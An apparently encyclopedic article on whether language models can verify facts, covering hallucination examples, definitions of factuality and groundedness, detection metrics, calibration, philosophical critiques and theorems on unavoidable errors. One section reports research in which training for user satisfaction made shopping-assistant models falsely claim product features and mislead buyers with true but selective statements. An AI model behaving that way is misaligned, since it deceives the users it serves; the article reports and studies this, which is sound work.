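# Can a language model verify information? How its factual reliability is tested

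## What a language model is and what verifying a claim requires

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Their writing is equally fluent whether the content is right or wrong. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how often the models produce false statements and how well they identify false statements in their own output or in other text.

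In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking three popular chatbots on 9 May 2025 for the title of first author Adam Kalai's dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", and Kalai submitted it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. Only ChatGPT named the right university, and none gave the right title or year. All three invented titles are plausible for a machine-learning dissertation, so a reader could not tell from the wording that they are false.

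### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words: DEEPSEEK, for instance, may enter the model as D, EEP, SEE and K. For any text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

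p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A language model assigns a probability to a particular string of words. This differs from the probability that the string is true, because a true statement can be phrased in many ways and each phrasing gets only a share of the total probability.

The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers fit the network to a very large body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how success is measured. The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 3 for one twentieth. The average penalty over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the network's parameters to lower it.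 The target at each step is the next token in the text, whether the sentence is true or false.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on human or automatic feedback. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems, writing code and being honest among the things models learn during reinforcement learning. Raschka instead says that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and learns to access it in post-training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, similarly regards most other techniques as ways of using a predictor trained on a very large corpus.

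The second stage can matter a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability measure, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an account of Kaplan's post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger thezvi concludes from OpenAI's published losses that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Evidence about what a base model can verify may therefore not apply to the assistant built on it.

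A model works closed-book when it answers from its parameters alone, as the three chatbots did. Most current assistants have a harness, the software that connects a model to tools. When the model outputs a search request, the harness runs the search and adds the pages it finds to the model's input. This is called retrieval, and it makes the probabilities of the next tokens depend on those pages too. A model asked about Kalai's dissertation only has to copy the title if its input includes a library record.

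A model that can run a program doesn't have to work out the answer itself. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model processes text as tokens, which don't show individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got the right answer, 1, by spelling the word out. A one-line program would also return 1, and its result wouldn't depend on the model's probabilities, although the model would still have to write the right program and report the output correctly.

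Kalai and colleagues point out that search does not help when a model miscounts letters. Search also sometimes finds nothing useful. The model can then guess or abstain (decline to answer), for example by saying "I don't know".

### Four meanings of "valid"

Kalai and colleagues divide plausible responses into valid ones and errors. Outside a formal model, calling an answer valid can mean that it is true, that a particular source supports it, that the language model's training data support it, or that it agrees with the model's other outputs.

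*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from Meta, gives two examples of how the correct answer depends on what it is checked against. In the first, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris had hosted the 2024 Games by the time of the example. In the second, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they were held according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Tokyo is consistent with the training data, Paris with the facts at the time of the example, and Mars with the document, so each answer passes a different test.

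| Latest Summer Olympics, asked in December 2024 | True? | Supported by the document? | Supported by the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | No | No | Yes |
| Paris | Yes | No | No |
| Mars | No | Yes | No |

A model can repeat any of the three answers in the table every time it is asked, so agreement among its answers is weak evidence that they are true. Disagreement is more informative, because at most one of several conflicting answers can be right. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew, it returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The birthday is in autumn, so all three dates were wrong. The three dissertation titles were also all wrong, but the conflict between them shows only that at most one could be right.

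Support in the training data is the hardest of the four for outsiders to establish, because developers seldom publish those data. Bang and colleagues instead draw questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on. They also ask about invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, because no source could support a description of them.

### Hallucination, factuality and groundedness

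The word "hallucination" has shifted between these questions. Researchers in machine translation first used it for output unrelated to the source text, and work on summarisation also judged output against the source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles themselves. They called it an intrinsic hallucination when a summary misrepresented material in the article. For example, one system described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London when the article had him as a candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that a reader could not infer from the article. Another system gave the year of the election as 2016, which was correct but not mentioned in the article. The journalist's own summary had added the same year.

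Maynez and colleagues call such a case a factual hallucination and consider it acceptable when it improves the summary. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations of some kind, but factual ones were uncommon, since over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Those figures describe systems from 2020, but the distinction is still used.

Chatbots often answer without a source document, and researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination in those answers. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separates conflict with real-world facts from unfaithfulness to the instructions or the supplied text. Bang and colleagues object that conflict with real-world facts is a separate problem from hallucination. They define an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data, so the Tokyo answer is out of date but not a hallucination.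 Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which would include the Tokyo answer. Tests that use different definitions can therefore report different hallucination rates for identical answers.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to settle what counts as a hallucination by making the standard explicit. An evaluator must specify a reference world (a document, a database, the real world), what the model can see of it, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. Each claim is then judged true, false or unknown, and an answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. In their example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the passage takes precedence,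 but correct if the real world does. Under this definition, a benchmark's designers must declare which standard they use, but the choice is left to them.

"Hallucination" mainly refers to a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported by the evidence it is supposedly based on. A hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the text the model received and extrinsic if it goes beyond that text.

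Factuality is agreement with the world, while groundedness is support in a named source, whether or not the source is right. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test groundedness by asking whether an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. Suppose a paragraph states that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released *Wonderwall Music* in November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes, although the listener has to work out his age from the dates. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures, so a statement copied accurately from an unreliable page also passes.

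### Verification as a yes/no decision

Verifying a claim means giving a verdict on it (supported, refuted or undecided) that depends reliably on whether the claim is true. A checker is any system that gives such verdicts, such as a language model, a model with search or a program that checks proofs. A judge model is a language model that grades another model's answers in a test.

The demanding requirement is that the verdict depend on whether the claim is true. A checker that marks everything "supported" is right about every true claim but verifies none of them, because it would have given the same verdict if the claim were false. The claim must also be definite enough to check. Long answers first have to be split into atomic claims, which are single statements that are true or false on their own. ChatGPT's reply about the dissertation contains at least three (title, university and year),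 one of which is true. In Rashkin and colleagues' example, "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until the conversation makes clear who "he" is and what time is meant.

If "undecided" is set aside, verification is a yes/no classification, and two rates describe how well a checker performs it. The detection rate is the share of false claims that the checker flags as false. The false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that it flags by mistake. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker flags 80 of those along with 90 of the 900 true ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. It gives the right verdict on 89% of the claims, but a checker that never flagged anything would be right on 90%. Fewer than half of its 170 flags are correct. It also flags 17% of the claims when only 10% are false, an overestimate that can be corrected if both rates are known.

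Kalai and colleagues' Is-It-Valid problem has the same form. A classifier must separate valid responses from randomly chosen errors in an even mixture of the two. A base model works as this classifier if we accept every response to which it assigns a probability above a fixed threshold. Their lower bound on a base model's errors relies on this construction.

Many checkers produce a score instead of a verdict. The score may be a probability computed from the tokens, a percentage the model writes out, or the output of a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as truth from the model's internal activations. Someone then has to choose a cutoff for treating a claim as suspect. A cutoff that flags more claims catches more false ones but also raises more false alarms.

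AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all possible thresholds for flagging a claim as false. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. If three false claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two true ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the false claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC does not guarantee that the threshold in use is a good one.

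### Calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of 100 answers given at 80% confidence should be correct. If the answers are independent, chance alone will often move that count by four or so in either direction. Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster, in which it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

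A model can be well calibrated but poor at detection, or the reverse. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions and attaches "60% confident" to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same confidence. Another model might attach 99% to each correct answer and 98% to each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but it is badly calibrated because every answer it marks as 98% confident is wrong.

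## The argument that a text predictor cannot verify anything

People who doubt that chatbots can check facts often start from the way developers train them. The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch gave a one-line version of this reasoning in Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?*: "There is no difference to a language model", Kirsch said, "between something that is true and something that's not." Written out, the argument has four premises:

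1. Developers train a language model to predict text.
2. What is probable in text differs from what is true.
3. A system trained only on text has no access to that difference.
4. Verifying a claim requires access to that difference.

The conclusion that a language model cannot verify anything follows only if the first premise means that models learn from text prediction and nothing else. The premises come from critics who were mostly addressing other questions, such as whether models understand language, what harm their fluent output can do, and what to call their errors.

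### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. Form is whatever we can observe of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to get across, and understanding as recovering what the speaker meant. Speakers of a language also share conventional meanings, which stay constant across an expression's uses. Bender and Koller leave open what a conventional meaning consists of, but they assume that it has an interpretation, such as a way of testing it for truth against a model of the world. This assumption connects their argument to verification, because a system that lacks conventional meanings has nothing to test.

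"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus, O, taps the underwater cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O can manage small talk, because those messages only have to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it replies with a phrase B often used, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept the answer, but only because A supplies its meaning. Later, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. O cannot help, because it would need to connect the words to the objects they refer to.

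Bender and Koller gave A's plea for help with a bear to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" A sensible answer from a newer model would not refute them, because it could come from advice about bears in the training data. They also propose two narrower tests in which the training data are less likely to supply the answer. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and then has to state how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller grant that both tests are unfair, but argue that the unfairness comes from what is missing from the training data.

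Bender and Koller's argument is about meaning, not accuracy. They warn against confusing what a speaker intends with the truth, since speakers make mistakes and lie. To conclude that a text predictor cannot verify anything, we have to add the premise that nothing can check a claim it does not understand.

### Parrots and bullshit

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) adopt the claim about meaning and consider its consequences. They call a language model a stochastic, or random, parrot, "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data according to probabilities but not meaning. In their view, it produces text without any intention to communicate or any model of the world or the reader. In one of their examples, GPT-3 was asked about the leader of the Russian mercenary company Wagner and produced a biography with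 a birth year, military units and postings. The biography is on topic and easy to follow, but Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that its coherence comes from readers, who are used to text written by people.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for the truth, unlike a lie, which requires the speaker to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT in a paper titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, and a post on the linguistics blog Language Log soon took the same title. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they follow from its design, which is meant to produce convincing text rather than accurate text.

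*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) summarises two forms of the charge that Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. The hard form is closer to one of Frankfurt's formulations, which Language Log quotes: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." Applying the hard form to a chatbot means attributing intentions to it, so the soft form is easier to defend. But the soft form implies little about accuracy, because a speaker who is indifferent to truth can still be right most of the time.

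### Do models learn only from predicting text?

Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they state that their arguments do not apply to a system trained on a task such as reading comprehension. The training data for such a task specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. One kind of dataset labels each pair of passage and hypothesis with a term such as "entailed". Assigning that label is close to judging whether a document supports a claim, as a checker does.

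Current assistants fall outside the definition too, because post-training adds feedback on their answers. The feedback can depend on whether a solution is correct or a program works. A model trained this way has received information about which answers are correct, at least on questions whose answers someone has marked or a program can test.

A defender of the argument can reply that feedback often rewards something other than truth. Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The model acts as a shopping assistant for a user who wants a product with a particular feature. It is told that the cheapest product has the feature, that it lacks the feature, or neither. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b.

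| What the model's input shows | Claims the feature is present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |

Liang and colleagues also asked whether the models had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. They define a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a statement when asked about it in a multiple-choice question. In the model's answer, y is 1 if it claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false, and r is the correlation between p and y. The index is near 1 when the claims have little to do with p, and near 0 when they follow p or systematically reverse it, as a liar's claims would. The training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become less committed to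 reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

Critics of chatbots can conclude that feedback doesn't guarantee truthfulness, since its effect depends on what the graders reward. But the same experiment is also evidence against the view that a model has no access to the truth at all. The index compares a model's claims with its own estimate of what is true, and the estimate stayed closer to the truth than the claims did. Critics can object that this estimate, p, is just another token probability, which the researchers obtained with a different prompt. The relevant facts were also in the model's input, so the experiment tests groundedness more than knowledge of the world. Rewarding correct answers instead of customer satisfaction would give a model a different incentive, but this is possible only where someone can establish the correct answer.

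### What text prediction can teach

A statement can be probable in text and still be false. The outdated Tokyo answer about the Olympics is one example, and a popular misconception may appear in print more often than its correction. But probability in text is still related to truth. People write that the capital of France is Paris far more often than they write that it is Berlin, because Paris is the capital.

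A model cannot predict text that nobody has written before just from how often that text has appeared. No model could memorise every possible sum, so to give a high probability to the right continuation of "48,317 + 6,254 =" it has to do something equivalent to addition. Predicting legal moves in an unfamiliar game record poses a similar problem. Researchers trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match. Whether larger models also represent which statements are true has to be tested by experiments on their activations.

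The claim that a text predictor has no access to the difference between probable and true is too strong. Its defenders could argue for a weaker version, that training rewards a model for tracking facts only where this helps it predict what people write. Where most writers repeat an error, training rewards the model for repeating it too. A model may therefore carry information about what is true and still produce a false sentence because that sentence is more likely in context.

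Another reply is that apparent skill can rest on shortcuts. Bender and Koller cite research on BERT, a Google language model that did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Its accuracy fell to chance when researchers added versions of the test items with one part negated. BERT had been relying on words that happened to go with the right answers. Its correct verdicts did not depend on whether the arguments held, so they did not amount to verification. This result is a good reason to test a checker with altered claims, but it is not evidence that every later model uses the same shortcuts.

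Bender and Koller report that colleagues objected to their Java example because the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should give for a certain input. A model could conceivably learn from them what programs do. Bender and Koller accept this, but add that a human developer would have to equip the model to identify and interpret the tests. It is not obvious why, since the expected outputs are part of the text. A model that worked out how they depend on the code would predict them better, and training would reward it for that. If a predictor can discover such relations without help, then text contains more than form in Bender and Koller's sense, and the predictor could use much of what people write, such as answer keys, tables of measurements and corrections.

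Bender and Koller also discuss systems that learn to translate from separate bodies of text in two languages, with no translated pairs. They write that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding. They still expect O's use of language to diverge eventually from that of someone who can connect words with things, and a sufficiently sensitive test to expose a system trained only on form. If they instead said of every task that it might not require understanding, their argument could not be refuted, but it would no longer predict that models will fail at anything, including fact-checking.

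*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) makes a more sweeping claim. It rejects the word "hallucination" because people apply it after the fact, when they judge an output to be false, and it argues that nothing meaningful separates one output from another "because there is no algorithm for truth". No general procedure can decide every question, but people check sums, dates and quotations without one. A checker only needs a method that works for the claims it is checking. The mathematical limits that researchers have proved are narrower and depend on specific assumptions.

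### Checking with tools

Even if a model had no way of its own to tell what is true, it could consult a search engine, a thermometer or a program that does arithmetic, and a proof checker can accept or reject the model's proofs. The verdict then depends partly on something other than how probable a piece of text is.

Critics answer that the model still writes the query and reads the result by predicting text, and that it can fail at both. In 2023, GPT-4 often could not put a problem into a form that the calculation program Wolfram Alpha would accept. Such failures show that checking with tools is fallible, to a degree that can be measured, but not that it is impossible.

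A more principled answer is that a search engine only returns more text, and O could read a thousand pages about coconuts without being able to recognize one. But people also verify many things by reading. We would normally say that someone has verified the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation if they looked it up in a library catalogue, even if they have never seen the dissertation. The catalogue is good evidence, whoever reads it, because a librarian recorded the title from the document itself. To verify claims of this kind, the reader needs a reliable connection to the facts, which may come through other people's records.

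The remaining argument applies only to a model that works closed-book. One can still ask whether a model that uses a proof checker has verified anything itself or has only passed on the checker's result. But the person who receives that result has more reason to ask how often the model and checker together are right.

### Three senses of "verify"

Part of the disagreement is over what "verify" means. It can mean reliably telling true claims from false ones, having good grounds for a verdict, or caring whether a claim is true.

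Taken literally, Kirsch's remark means that models cannot distinguish true statements from false ones. But in the same article, Kirsch supports a method that asks a model the same question several times and treats answers with conflicting meanings as a warning sign. Kirsch thinks it worthwhile to "sample a bit more and pay a little extra" to avoid hallucinations. The method could not work if nothing in a model's outputs distinguished true from false. The remark is more plausible as a claim that a model generates true and false sentences by the same process, often in an equally confident tone.

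Bender and Koller come closer to asking whether a model has grounds for what it says. They object that nothing connects O's words to coconuts or bears, however apt its replies. The bullshit thesis is about whether a model cares if what it says is true. Fintan O'Toole, in The Irish Times (2023), separates this from accuracy, writing that chatbots may become increasingly accurate in a narrow sense "but they can never cease to be phony". In his view, ChatGPT, unlike a writer, has nothing at stake in a text.

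Verifying can mean distinguishing true claims from false ones, having grounds for a claim, or caring about the truth, and these can occur separately. A proof checker distinguishes valid proofs from invalid ones without understanding the theorems or caring about the truth. A conscientious archivist cares about the truth but may still miss a good forgery. The argument against text predictors is persuasive largely because it switches between these senses. Its premise that verifying requires some contact with the world is most convincing if verifying means having grounds or caring about the truth. But readers usually conclude that a model's verdicts on claims are worthless, which is about whether it can distinguish true claims from false ones.

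To settle whether a system can tell true claims from false ones, researchers can measure its detection and false-alarm rates on claims whose truth they already know. The answer does not depend on a theory of meaning, though it may differ between arithmetic, medicine and local history, and may change with the next model.

Tests can only partly establish whether a system has good grounds for its verdicts. A researcher can change the document a verdict is supposed to be based on and see whether the verdict changes too. If it does not, the verdict was not really based on the document. But this test cannot determine whether a reliable process is enough to give a system good grounds. Some philosophers hold that it is. Others hold that whoever judges a claim must also understand the reasons for the verdict, so even a perfect record would not show that the system has good grounds.

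The Bullshit Index measures something that resembles caring about truth, namely whether a model's claims follow its own estimates of what is true. Liang and colleagues also looked at paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead. For example, an investment assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risks. A checker that examined the assistant's statements one at a time would find nothing false. In the shopping scenarios, training for user satisfaction made paltering more common, and the loss to buyers associated with it nearly doubled. The index cannot show whether a model that avoided such tactics would really care about truth or only behave as if it did.

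### Replies since 2024

Much of the recent philosophical argument is about whether a machine can be indifferent to truth. Indifference seems to be a state of mind, and a stone's lack of attitudes does not make it indifferent to truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply that ChatGPT, unlike a stone, produces text that looks like a series of assertions, and that its makers designed it to do so.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) locates the indifference to truth in the training objective, which avoids the question of whether a model has a mind. It argues that a system "whose reward function is indifferent to truth is already bullshitting", whatever the system intends, if it intends anything. This makes the charge easier to assess, but the charge then depends on how the model was trained. It fits a model rewarded for pleasing users well, and one rewarded for correct answers less well. A single assistant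 may have been trained both ways.

Other philosophers define bullshitting without referring to mental states. They count a machine as bullshitting when it answers a factual question without any step that assesses whether the answer is true. A model that checks its draft against outside sources before replying would not be bullshitting, even if the sources were poor and the reply false. Verification requires much more, because the verdict must depend reliably on the facts. Still, under this definition a developer could stop a model from bullshitting, so bullshitting is not part of a model's nature.

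Liang and colleagues, by contrast, treat models as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. They infer what a model in effect intends from the outcomes it prioritises, and what it in effect believes from its internal probabilities. They contrast this approach with that of Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, who hold that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense and define a language model's bullshit by its designers' intent.

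Routledge offers the most direct rebuttal in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), arguing that the Frankfurtian critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. Routledge finds that earlier responses to Hicks, Humphries and Slater failed to meet their case on its own terms or met only part of it. The rebuttal depends on what it means for an artefact to have a function, and draws on the philosopher Larry Wright, among others. For Wright, a thing's function is roughly the effect that explains why the thing is there. This bears on the claim that ChatGPT's function is to produce convincing text. If developers keep one version of a model and discard another because it answers more questions correctly, accuracy partly explains why that version exists. On Wright's account, accuracy would then arguably be one of the model's functions, alongside fluency.

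Routledge also objects on practical grounds that talk of bullshit is counterproductive in education because it undermines efforts to reduce harm and obscures useful applications. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a shorter article for Times Higher Education, Routledge (2025) asks for concepts that identify specific kinds of bad output or use instead of a blanket moral judgement. Liang and colleagues' categories, such as paltering and unverified claims, are more specific in this way, although they still call them bullshit.

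In the original criticism, Bender, Gebru and colleagues also observe that synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person or organisation being accountable for its truth. This concern holds regardless of what models understand or care about. The paper mentions a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after machine translation had turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them" in Hebrew. A more accurate translator would make fewer such errors, but someone would still have to answer for the rest.

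## What has been proved about unavoidable errors and their detection

Some theorems about language models give conditions under which a model must produce false statements, and others concern whether a program can detect such statements. Kalai and colleagues connect the two by deriving a minimum error rate for a base model from how badly it would do as a checker.

### The Is-It-Valid reduction

Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set X of plausible texts, which may be single statements or whole documents. Each text belongs either to V, the valid texts, or to E, the errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each. The training text comes from a probability distribution p that never produces an error, so p(V) = 1. The base model has its own distribution, p̂, which training fits to p. Its error rate is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E:

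err = p̂(E)

The Is-It-Valid problem calls for verdicts instead of new text. Toss a fair coin. On heads, draw a text from p, which is always valid. On tails, pick one of the errors in E, all with the same chance. A classifier must label the text as valid or as an error without seeing the coin. To turn the base model into a classifier, Kalai and colleagues compute the probability p̂(x) that it gives to the text x, and accept x as valid if this is greater than 1/|E|. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv. They prove that for every base model

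err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, compares the model with its training text. Here A is the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold.

The classifier's two kinds of mistake are counted separately in the proof. One kind is accepting an error. The test picks any given error with probability 1/(2|E|), but the classifier accepts only errors that the model generates with probability greater than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high. The model's total rate of generating accepted errors is therefore at least twice their contribution to err_iiv.

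Now suppose the classifier rejects a valid text. Let B be the set of texts at or below the threshold. Training text falls in B with probability p(B) and makes up half of the test, so these mistakes contribute p(B)/2. The model generates texts in B with probability at least p(B) − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since there are only |V| of them and the model generates each text in B with probability at most 1/|E|. The model therefore generates errors with probability at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

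Suppose X contains the 365 possible statements of one person's birthday, and the model has no information about the date, so it gives each statement a probability of 1/365. One statement is valid and the other 364 are errors. Every probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all the statements, including the right one, and err_iiv is 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

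The inequality also limits how bad the classifier can be:

err_iiv ≤ (err + |V|/|E| + δ) / 2

If 10% of a base model's texts are errors, δ is 0.02 and |V|/|E| is negligible, then labels based on its probabilities are wrong in at most 6% of Is-It-Valid cases. A base model that seldom errs and fits its data well must therefore be fairly good at this kind of checking, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that a text predictor cannot verify anything. However, the errors in the test are random members of E, so they may be easier to spot than the errors that models tend to make or people tend to believe.

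### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average penalty for giving the training text a low probability. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The loss then changes by

ln(s · p̂(A) + p̂(B)) − p(A) · ln s

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. If the model gives A a probability of 70% when 80% of the training text falls in A, the slope is −0.1, so a slightly larger s would lower the loss. A model whose loss has reached a minimum must therefore have δ = 0, if training could have made this adjustment.

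This condition is much weaker than a perfect fit. A model that has learned nothing and gives every text in X the same probability also has δ = 0. The condition is also weaker than ordinary calibration, because it compares the model with the training text at only one threshold. It doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors come from fitting a distribution to a finite amount of text, whatever the method.

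### Facts that appear only once

The bound is informative only where err_iiv is large. It can be large because the model is too simple for the pattern. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so after "She lost it and was completely out of" it uses only "out of", and it gives "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities as it would if the sentence began with "He". If the two beginnings are equally common, it must err at least half the time. A model that uses more of the sentence can avoid this, but a better model does not help with facts that follow no pattern.

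In Kalai and colleagues' definition of arbitrary facts, each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a list of equally likely candidates, independently of the answers to other questions. The training data are N examples, each a question with either its right answer or "I don't know", both of which count as valid replies. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with their right answer in exactly one example, divided by N.

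Suppose that ten examples give birthdays: six for Einstein, two for Marie Curie and one each for two unknown people. The theorem uses the singleton rate, which is the share of examples about people who appear only once, here 2/10, or 0.20. Kalai and colleagues loosely describe it as the fraction of birthday facts that appear once, which would be one half here, since two of the four people appear once.

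Singletons matter because, by an estimate due to Alan Turing, the share of observations that have occurred exactly once closely approximates the probability that the next one will be new. A model's probabilities cannot depend on an answer that was absent from its training data, so the proof can treat that answer as if it were picked at random after training. On questions with unseen answers, the classifier therefore does no better than a coin toss on average, whichever candidates it accepts. This means err_iiv is at least about half the probability of meeting such a question, which sr estimates.

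Theorem 2 makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method yields a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and the minimum is over all questions. The term with N, the sampling term, allows for an unrepresentative sample. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates, and 2/364 is about 0.005. If the singleton rate is 0.20 and δ = 0, then with N = 10⁸ the sampling term is about 0.015 and the bound is about 0.18. With N = 10⁶ the sampling term is about 0.118 and the bound is about 0.08.

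The theorem also gives an upper bound on the error rate of one simple method. This method memorises the answers in the data and guesses evenly among the candidates for the other questions, abstaining at the same rate as the training text. It has δ = 0, and with the same 99% probability its error rate is at most the figure in the last column.

| Training examples | Minimum error rate | Upper limit for the simple method |
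|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | None (the formula is negative) | 0.33 |
| 10⁶ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 10⁸ | 0.18 | 0.20 |

These rates are averages that weight each question by how often it comes up in the training text. Errors should be more common than average in answers about obscure people and less common in answers about famous people such as Einstein.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the problem, because a calibrated model abstains only as often as the training text does. A model that abstained on every question whose answer it had never seen would make no errors, but it would assign "I don't know" about 0.20 more probability than the training text does. δ would then be about 0.20, and the bound would no longer imply any errors.

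### The forerunner and an experimental test

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already linked errors to facts that appear only once in the training data, though their setting had no questions or abstentions. They noted that a model which gives every string some probability will trivially produce a falsehood now and then, so their theorem concerns how often this happens. The hallucination rate is at least roughly the probability of statements missing from the training data, minus the model's miscalibration.

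Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid making false statements by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. All the training statements are true in this setting, so any false statement must be new. They prove that, with high probability, a model that produces new statements will also produce false ones.

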